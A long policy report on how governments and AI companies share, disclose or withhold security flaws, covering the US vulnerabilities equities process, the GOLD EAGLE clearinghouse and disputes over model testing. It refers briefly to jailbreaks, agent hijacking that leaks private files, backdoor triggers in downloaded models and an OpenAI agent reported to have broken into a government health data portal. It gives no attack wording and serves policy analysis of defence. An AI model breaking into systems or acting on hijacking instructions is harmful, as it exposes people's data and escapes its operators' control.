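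| An antitrust case for discussing threats with competitors | Exempts the sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust law |
| A rival or a journalist getting the report through a public records request | Exempts the report from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
| Losing trade secret protection or legal privilege by telling the government | Preserves both |
| An agency using the report for other purposes, including regulation | Limits what agencies may do with the information |

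The act also requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat before it shares anything.

A company's protection covers only the sharing of information, so a customer harmed by a flaw could still sue over the flaw itself. The protection may also not cover every model vulnerability. An ordinary software flaw in an AI product clearly qualifies, and a hijacking that makes an agent send out private files probably does too. A jailbreak may not qualify, because it arguably falls outside the legal definition of a security vulnerability. A company that reports a jailbreak to CAISI may have to rely on the confidentiality terms of its agreement with the centre.

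### Lapses and extensions

Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and has struggled to renew it since.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | The act expired, and the protections lapsed for about six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which also covered the earlier gap |
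| 2 September 2026 | Trump signed a temporary funding law that extended it to 11 December |

At the start of December 2026, the act was in force but due to expire within days. Few people in the debate want it to lapse. The House of Representatives passed a defence policy bill that would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The bill would also add a legal definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time.

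The main obstacle to a long-term renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul wants any such renewal to include a provision on speech. The renewal could bypass his committee as part of the defence bill, but that bill is caught up in a separate dispute over funding for the war with Iran.

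On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that would keep the government open and might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Thune said negotiations were continuing and the text might come out that weekend.

It is hard to say how much damage another lapse would do. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that targeted US telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the hackers in the United States, and information about them reached 80 other countries. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse in autumn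 2025 seems to have had only a limited effect on how much companies shared.

Both accounts could be right. Companies that have shared information for ten years may continue for six weeks without legal protections if they expect Congress to restore them. They may be less willing to start something new, such as regularly reporting weaknesses in unreleased models, under a law that could expire within days.

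### GOLD EAGLE

The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, which collects reports of flaws in software and networks, depends heavily on this kind of sharing. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. In *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley says the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it.

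Suppose a bank and an AI company scan the same widely used open-source software and find the same flaw. Without coordination, they may each spend days confirming it, and the software's volunteer maintainers may get two reports that describe the flaw differently. Under GOLD EAGLE, both would send the flaw to a single intake platform, which the government built with help from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Staff would confirm the flaw was real, and engineers from government and industry would then decide how urgent it was and work on a repair. The clearinghouse is also meant to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice and to help distribute patches.

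At the launch, officials said the clearinghouse was already receiving and checking flaws, but they were still building a way to pass the details on without leaks. Sharing the details securely may be the hardest part of the project, because a collection of unrepaired flaws from many companies would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and each organisation that receives the details is another place someone could steal them from.

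A senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the 2015 act. The clearinghouse asks competitors to pool information, which might raise antitrust questions without the act, and to tell the government about weaknesses in systems their customers rely on. If the act lapsed, a company's lawyers might well advise against taking part. Protect Democracy points out that the act doesn't create GOLD EAGLE or give the government authority to run it. The clearinghouse could therefore stay open without the act, but it might receive much less information.

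Banks have another reason to hesitate, because the regulator of national banks is also part of the Treasury. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says that banking regulators may eventually refer to GOLD EAGLE in their guidance to banks on handling vulnerabilities. A bank might then feel that it had little choice but to join, although the programme is voluntary. At the launch it was also unclear how companies could join or how the clearinghouse would protect the information they sent.

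A month later, outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. Even that more modest service would be useful, because AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

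GOLD EAGLE could handle a bug in the software around a model, such as a weakness in a programming tool that customers install, but its published description does not obviously cover jailbreaks, for which there is no patch to distribute. It is also unclear whether the clearinghouse would accept a report of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the models' own behaviour was part of the problem.

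### Between companies

AI companies also need to warn each other, because an attack that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models, as happened in the 2026 hijacking competition. A company that discovers such an attack can protect its own customers, but its competitors' customers may remain exposed until somebody tells those competitors.

The main channel for sharing this information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement lets the companies confidentially discuss problems they would not want to publish. Anthropic also chose to share its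 approach to the nuclear classifier through the forum.

Competition makes it difficult for companies to share information about vulnerabilities. A company that describes a new jailbreak may reveal to its rivals how its safeguards work, and a rival could use the information to win over a worried customer. Competitors who agree on how to restrict their products may also worry about antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 helps when they share cyber threat indicators, but it is less clear that it helps when they compare what their models can do in biology.

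The forum is also made up of large developers. A hospital that uses an AI agent to handle its email is not a member, but it may need to change the agent's permissions as soon as someone finds a new way to hijack the agent. Other industries have dealt with a similar problem by setting up information sharing and analysis centres. Members send reports of attacks to the centre, which can remove the victim's name and warn everyone else.

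The Trump administration proposed a centre of this kind for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and it would give operators of critical infrastructure information about threats to AI security. Such a centre could be especially useful for agent hijacking, but it would have to avoid duplicating GOLD EAGLE, which already collects reports of software flaws from some of the same organisations.

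Companies and agencies need to know who else may see a report they share. Security specialists use labels called the Traffic Light Protocol for this. A report marked red is only for named recipients. Amber allows an organisation to share the report with its own staff and clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within a trusted community, and clear allows sharing with anyone.

These labels have no legal force, and people sometimes ignore the informal agreements behind them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two broken embargoes in one week of October 2026. In one case, details of a serious flaw appeared a day early. A researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to use it before most administrators had heard of it. AI tools make such leaks more dangerous because they can cut the time from a flaw's publication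 to a working attack to a few hours.

### Between governments

Governments have a stricter rule for intelligence. A country that receives it from an ally normally needs the ally's consent to pass it to anyone else. This rule, often called *originator control* or the third-party rule, encourages sharing because the country that provided the intelligence keeps some control over it. The United States and Britain have exchanged signals intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946.

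The rule can slow down a joint investigation. Suppose the NSA tells GCHQ how a hostile state is attacking AI agents, and GCHQ thinks AISI should use the method in a test. GCHQ may need the NSA's permission to tell AISI, and AISI may need permission again before it explains the results to the company, even if the company is American.

An AI model belongs to the company that made it, so the rule does not automatically apply. A company can let a foreign government test its model unless a law or a contract prevents it. But in 2026, the White House tried to gain similar control over where American companies' models went.

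The change was noticeable because AISI had previously had unusually good access. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days after the announcement, The Star reported. But AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to include more partners, some of them abroad, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* on the Greek news site enikos.gr.

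On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

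AISI gave a calmer account. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had already written to a parliamentary committee that month to acknowledge that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. He pointed out that no organisation outside the United States had received it, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That test fits the official's description of the policy only if the US government had examined Astra first. He also said that AISI spoke with companies, including Anthropic, every day.

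The American argument has some merit. A model skilled at hacking may find weaknesses in American networks, and limiting early access gives defenders more time to fix them. Every additional tester also gives thieves another target. Someone defending the request could add that testing itself can go wrong, since AISI had to pause its riskiest hacking tests in August.

But even a delay can easily keep AISI from testing a model before its release, because outside testers often get only a few days and the US review could take up all of them. The company would then release the model without the chance to fix flaws AISI would have found. Given AISI's success against GPT-5.5's safeguards, this would be a loss to American users as well as British ones. Other countries are also exposed to risks from American models. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent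 had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

The request also made the companies choose between disappointing a respected tester and annoying their own government. A short delay with a fixed end date would have addressed most of the stated concern about American systems and still left AISI some time, but the reports of the request mentioned no end date.

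On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed this policy, so that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day and was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. He was more cautious when asked how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

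## Whether a flaw should be fixed, published or kept secret

When a government learns of a flaw, it can tell the developer, warn the public or keep the flaw secret for its own use. An agency that both defends systems and breaks into them faces a conflict, because its targets often use the same products as the people it protects. If the NSA keeps secret a flaw that lets it hijack a foreign ministry's AI email agent, anyone else who finds the flaw could use it to read the mail of an Ohio hospital that has the same agent. Officials use the term *equities decision* for the choice between having a flaw fixed and keeping it secret, because different parts of the government have a stake, or equity, in the result.

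The departments of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security might want to disclose a flaw, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are more likely to want to keep it secret, according to OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the Search for Buried Treasure and the US Government*. However, Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers about them.

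### How the United States decides

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it created in 2010 and kept secret until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosure. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, has since said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws from 2010 to 2013, and not in the way the rules required.

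The process covers *zero-days*, which are flaws that a product's maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix.

1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, their representatives on a review board vote.
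4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year. It also has one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also take a middle course, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

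The first Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked secret NSA attack tools, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported. The NSA runs the secretariat. The board includes the Defense Department, the CIA and the Justice Department, but also Homeland Security, the Treasury, State, Energy and Commerce. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, therefore has a vote.

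Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix. It weighs these against what the agencies could learn by exploiting the flaw, and considers the effect on American companies and allies. It should choose disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

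Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can measure the risk well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to do so. It might know how many of its customers used a piece of code, but not how many other companies had built that code into medical devices or banking machines. The same difficulty arises with AI models, because many businesses build products on a model without telling their customers which one.

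An agency does not have to submit a flaw to the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under certain agreements, but it must report these exclusions to the board's chair. A separate law requires an annual report to Congress on purchases by intelligence agencies, and this report may be classified, according to CounselStack's *50 U.S.C. § 3242*.

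The public sees very little of the results. FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 3316a* requires ODNI to publish an unclassified appendix to its annual report on the process. The appendix should give the number of flaws disclosed and the number since patched. The requirement dates back to 2018, but ODNI had released only one appendix by early 2025. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new ones and 10 it had kept secret in earlier years, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. ODNI could not say how many had been patched because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

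It also did not say how many flaws the board had kept. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, when the board disclosed 39 flaws, it kept about four at most. Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher at Columbia University, reached a similar figure by other means. Healey (2022) recalled his team's earlier estimate that the government probably kept fewer than ten new zero-days a year. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) reported that he put the NSA's whole collection at dozens, with moderate confidence. None of these figures is reliable for flaws that agencies bought or received from allies.

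*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) found that the process lacked enough accountability, transparency and public trust. Civil liberties groups have asked the government to review every flaw individually and to disclose all of them after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who both used to work for intelligence agencies, called that "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". Once a flaw is public, a foreign government can stop an agency's future operations that rely on it and search old records for signs of past ones.

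The preference for disclosure is only a policy. Congress has written the reporting duty into law but not the process itself, so a president can change the rules as long as the administration tells the intelligence committees. The 2017 charter called for the White House cybersecurity coordinator to direct the process, but that post was eliminated in 2018, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities*. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the second Trump administration making secrecy the default.

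### How Britain decides

In November 2018, GCHQ published an outline of its own equities process, which also starts from a preference for disclosure. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first and pass the harder cases to an Equity Board, whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief executive oversees the process and can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and, if necessary, the foreign secretary.

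The reviewers ask whether anyone could repair the flaw or otherwise reduce the risk, how much GCHQ needs the flaw, and what harm could follow if someone else found it. At least once a year, they review any decision to keep a flaw secret. The process does not cover flaws that an ally has already considered under its own rules, flaws in products that their makers no longer support, or products that are insecure by design.

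In Britain, the defenders chair the equities process, but they work for the same organisation as the hackers. In the United States, departments without hackers can vote, although the agencies that want to keep a flaw may outvote them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of the British intelligence agencies, oversees their use of their powers and reviews how the British process works. GCHQ does not publish an annual count of the flaws it keeps.

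### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

An agency can more easily justify keeping a flaw secret if nobody else is likely to find it. American officials call this idea "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Buchanan describes it as a broader approach to spying, in which the United States relies on methods that its adversaries cannot match, for example because they lack the NSA's mathematicians and supercomputers. A secret flaw meets this standard only until someone else finds it.

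If someone else has a constant yearly chance *r* of finding a flaw, the chance that it is found within *t* years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. Two studies from 2017 give very different values for *r*. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 zero-days from a private collection and found that outsiders had publicly disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. In a Harvard paper, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

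| Yearly rate of discovery by others | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| 20% (top of the Harvard range) | 20% | 49% | 79% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 88% | 99% |

The last column matters because the flaws in RAND's collection typically survived for about seven years. Within three years, an agency with 50 secret flaws should expect others to find about 8 of them at RAND's rate and about 24 at the Harvard rate.

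Neither study measured quite what an agency needs to know. RAND could count only discoveries that became public, so it missed anyone who found a flaw and quietly used it. The Harvard study covered popular products in which many researchers were looking for flaws to earn rewards, and the rediscovery rate may be lower for an obscure industrial controller.

### What AI-driven discovery changes

Both studies predate AI models that can search software for flaws on their own. The number of flaws added to the public CVE catalogue each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears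 of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. The CVE catalogue grew by 48,171 flaws in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

If software contains an enormous number of flaws, two people searching the same program may seldom find the same one, so more discoveries don't necessarily mean more rediscoveries. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security company's commentary in Federal News Network, offers some support for this. The company's team reproduced flaws that Mythos had found in widely used open-source software, then found 12 more in the same code.

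There is also evidence that different people find the same flaws. In April the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports told him that when one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand's case probably exaggerates the overlap, because a way to get goods for free is an obvious thing to look for. But people who use similar models to search the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws.

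Criminals also look for flaws. Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that it had caught criminals using an AI model to help find a zero-day and build an attack on it. The criminals had planned to use the attack on a large scale, but Google helped the software's maker patch the flaw first.

For popular software that current models can search, the 2017 rates are therefore probably too low, though researchers would have to repeat the studies to learn by how much. An annual rate of 50% may be too high for most products. If it were right, an agency that kept a flaw secret for three years would have a one-in-eight chance that nobody else found it in that time.

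AI also makes keeping a flaw secret less valuable to the agency. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that being first to use AI in this field brings a large but temporary advantage. If an agency's models can quickly find another way into a target, the agency gives up less by disclosing a flaw it has already found.

The best argument against reporting a flaw is that there is already a backlog of repairs. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* identifies checking reports and installing patches as the new limits. Fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found were fully patched when the Federal News Network commentary appeared in June, so an official might reasonably doubt that one more report would help. Patches can even help attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. Anand used a language model to turn a set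 of published patches into a working attack in 30 minutes.

This argument is weaker for the flaws agencies most want to keep secret. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most reports can probably wait. But an agency keeps a flaw secret because it works against a target worth attacking. That makes the flaw far more dangerous than the average disclosed one, so it should be among the first to be fixed.

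The review board would also struggle with the volume, because a procedure with votes and individual recommendations can handle a few dozen flaws a year but not the thousands that an agency's models could find. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to deal with the coming increase. One workable rule would be to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency asked within a few days to keep it secret.

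### What agencies did with earlier flaws

A company deciding whether to trust the NSA can look at the agency's record. In the most damaging case, the NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue. After learning that someone had stolen the tool, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

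In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. A second attack, NotPetya, followed in June. The Washington Times (2017) and Flashpoint (2017) linked such attacks to the pressure that led the White House to publish its charter that November.

The rediscovery formula would not have predicted this, because it does not account for theft. Microsoft had also released a patch two months before WannaCry, but the victims had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, many more computers would probably have been patched, but some would still have been exposed.

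An earlier Shadow Brokers leak revealed that the NSA had known of flaws in network equipment made by Cisco and other companies and kept them secret. Healey concluded that the agency had probably followed the letter of the president's policy but had almost certainly violated its intent. The best defence he could find was that the NSA might have been watching for signs that anyone else knew about the Cisco flaw, so it could warn the company if necessary.

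The NSA has also faced accusations of creating a weakness. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates random numbers for encryption, in a standard that the NSA had helped write. The algorithm uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Whoever chose the points could know a secret number connecting them, which would let them predict the algorithm's future output from a short sample and decrypt traffic that seemed secure.

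Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its software. They had replaced one of the algorithm's points with their own, which let them use a weakness that only one party was supposed to be able to use. The affair also hurt the credibility of NIST, which now houses CAISI and needs companies to believe that its technical advice is independent.

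In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, which could have let an attacker disguise malicious software as a trusted company's product. Microsoft issued a patch and, with the NSA's permission, publicly credited the agency as the source. By reporting the flaw, the NSA gave up something that would have been useful to spies.

These cases do not justify refusing to cooperate with the NSA or trusting it completely. The NSA has reported serious flaws, and the government says it reports most of the flaws it reviews, but a company cannot assume that it will hear about any particular flaw. A company that gives the agency a model to test would do better to get a written promise that the agency will report every flaw it finds to the company by a fixed date.

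### China's rule on reporting flaws

China gives the state a much stronger claim to information about flaws. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report any flaw they learn of to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, according to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. Researchers are not allowed to publicise zero-days or pass them to foreign brokers. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports go into a national database that China's spy agency can see.

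Within three months, an Alibaba researcher found an extremely serious flaw in free software from the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit. He reported it to Apache, as researchers elsewhere would have done, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba as punishment. Che presents the rule as a response to the NSA's hoarding of flaws. The journalist Nicole Perlroth told Che that China-linked hackers used far more zero-days after the rule took effect.

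The European Union also requires quick reports, but its rule is narrower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has 24 hours to notify the authorities once attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). The Chinese ministry, by contrast, can learn about a flaw before anyone has exploited or fixed it.

If the Chinese rule covers flaws in AI models, a British or American tester who reports one to Alibaba should expect the ministry to know within two days. The tester might still want to tell Alibaba, but should probably warn users at the same time.

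### Jailbreaks, backdoors and flaws found by models

Officials designed the US process for ordinary software, and it is not clear how much of it applies to AI models. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would require a review of AI security vulnerabilities under the process, according to BillTrack50's summary. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* records a vote of 14 to 3. The provision suggests that the senators did not think the existing rules were enough.

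The process works reasonably well for bugs in the software around a model. It also works for agent hijacking that exposes private files, although the developer may only be able to make the attack less reliable.

The 2017 charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features, so an agency could argue that it has no duty to submit a jailbreak for review. But the agency also has less to gain from keeping a jailbreak secret. Developers already supply government testers with models that have no safeguards, so it would need a secret jailbreak mainly for models it could not get by agreement. Others may also soon find a similar jailbreak, given that AISI needed only six hours to build a universal one for GPT-5.5. The government should therefore tell the developer under almost any version of the rediscovery calculation.

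A backdoor in a foreign model presents the opposite problem, because the developer may have put it there. If an American agency found the trigger for a backdoor in a Chinese model that companies around the world had downloaded, telling the developer would mostly reveal that the agency knew. Users could stop using the model or isolate it if the agency warned them. But the agency might prefer to keep the trigger secret and use it against foreign organisations that run the model, or it might need to protect the intelligence source that helped it find the trigger.

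The middle course in the US process would help with the second concern. The government could quietly warn hospitals and utilities, or publish a recommendation to disconnect the model from the internet without explaining how it knew of the risk. Using the backdoor is harder to defend, because whoever planted it already knows the trigger and the government can't claim that "nobody but us" could exploit it.

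The hardest case for a joint investigation is a flaw that a company's model finds in somebody else's software during a government test. Suppose CAISI uses a model to examine a web browser and the model finds a zero-day. The company supplied the model and the government ran the test, so either could claim the discovery. If the company found the flaw on its own computers, it could tell the browser's maker without asking anyone, but if the NSA ran the test in a classified facility, the company might never learn that its model had found anything.

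The flaw should then go through the equities process as a government discovery. But the charter recognises restrictions from agreements with partners, and the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 has unpublished rules on confidentiality and non-disclosure. An agency might argue that such an agreement exempts the flaw from review. The parties could avoid this dispute by agreeing before the test to report all flaws in third-party software to its maker, perhaps through GOLD EAGLE, unless the board votes to keep them secret.

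The Senate bill before the U.S. Congress would have the NSA's AI centre open a test facility to outside researchers, who could examine unreleased models with the developers' consent. The NSA's director would have to give developers relevant security guidance based on those tests. The director would have some discretion over what counts as "relevant", but the duty would be firmer than the executive order's promise to share assessments "as appropriate".

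### The NSA's use of Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model can find zero-days, and the NSA has reportedly been trying it out on foreign networks. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations. The New York Times later described the use more cautiously, as experimental, Defense One noted.

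A weakness in a foreign network may be just a bad password or a careless setting, which no software maker could patch. But Mythos could also find a zero-day in a product on that network, and American organisations may well use the same product. Nothing in the published rules suggests that a flaw would be exempt from the equities process because the NSA found it with a commercial tool.

The claim that "nobody but us" can find it is especially weak for such a flaw. By June Anthropic had expanded Mythos access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, and many of them were using it to look for flaws to repair. Any of them might find the flaw the NSA had kept secret. Other developers have since released models with similar abilities. The NSA's skill in directing the model may give it a lead over these organisations, though perhaps only a brief one.

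Anthropic runs a programme to get flaws fixed, but it also reportedly has engineers at an agency that has reasons to leave some flaws unfixed. If one of those engineers saw a serious zero-day on a classified system, secrecy rules could forbid them to tell Anthropic's disclosure team. The public reports contain no evidence that this has happened.

### Telling the developer and telling the public

An agency that decides against secrecy does not have to tell everyone at once. Most security researchers follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which they tell the developer privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, popularised a 90-day limit on the time allowed. Publication puts pressure on developers to fix flaws. In the 1990s, according to Che, companies often ignored or threatened people who reported flaws privately, so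 hackers began posting them publicly.

How long to wait before publishing a flaw depends on who has to act. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent on its own computers within a day, so an immediate public warning would have added little protection. Customers might still want to know afterwards, to check whether anyone had used their accounts before the repair. If the flaw is in a model that people have downloaded, or in a programming tool on their own machines, they can't protect themselves until someone tells them about it.

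When a jailbreak or hijacking method works on several companies' models, the testers need to tell all of those companies privately. They also need to set a publication date that does not depend on a complete fix, which may never come. They could then publish the general method and the names of the products they tested, but leave out the exact wording of the attack.

AI is making it riskier to keep flaws secret for long. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor was ready.

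A case from the autumn shows that timing the disclosure of a flaw is difficult even when everyone behaves well. In August, researchers using AI models, including one from OpenAI, found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. They reported them privately, and PHP's maintainers spent two months fixing them. Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. On 21 October the NSA advised organisations that could not fix their websites immediately to take them offline. A week after publication, when any attacker could read about the flaws, operators in the United States had patched just over a quarter of their exposed services and those in China only 4%, Che reports.

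## When cooperation is voluntary and when it is compelled

AI companies have mostly let government testers examine their models by agreement. But in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, blacklisted the company in a separate dispute, and publicly pressed Meta to join its testing programme. Other companies saw this, so it is not always clear how freely they entered into later agreements.

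Cooperation is voluntary when a company can refuse without penalty, knows the terms before it agrees, and can withdraw later. Losing government contracts unrelated to testing would count as a penalty. By this standard, CAISI's first agreements look voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI waited until May 2026 and suffered no obvious harm.

It is less clear that cooperation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. Protect Democracy says the administration has shown the terms only to selected companies, so other developers can't know what they would be agreeing to. The lobbying firm BGR noted that a draft in May would have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, while some industry officials had wanted 14, and that the industry still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the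 Commerce Department used a different law against two models that Anthropic had just released.

### The June export directive

The models were two versions of the same system. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped red-team Fable's safeguards before its release on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

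On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to supply either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

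The letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no technical details. Officials told the company orally that the problem was a jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws, and in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

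An official could still defend a short pause as a precaution while testers look for more powerful prompts. If a simple prompt got past the safeguards once, a better one might have unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, and foreign spies would have had the same access to Fable as everyone else. But that risk wasn't a reason for the order to cut off Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have helped to repair the model.

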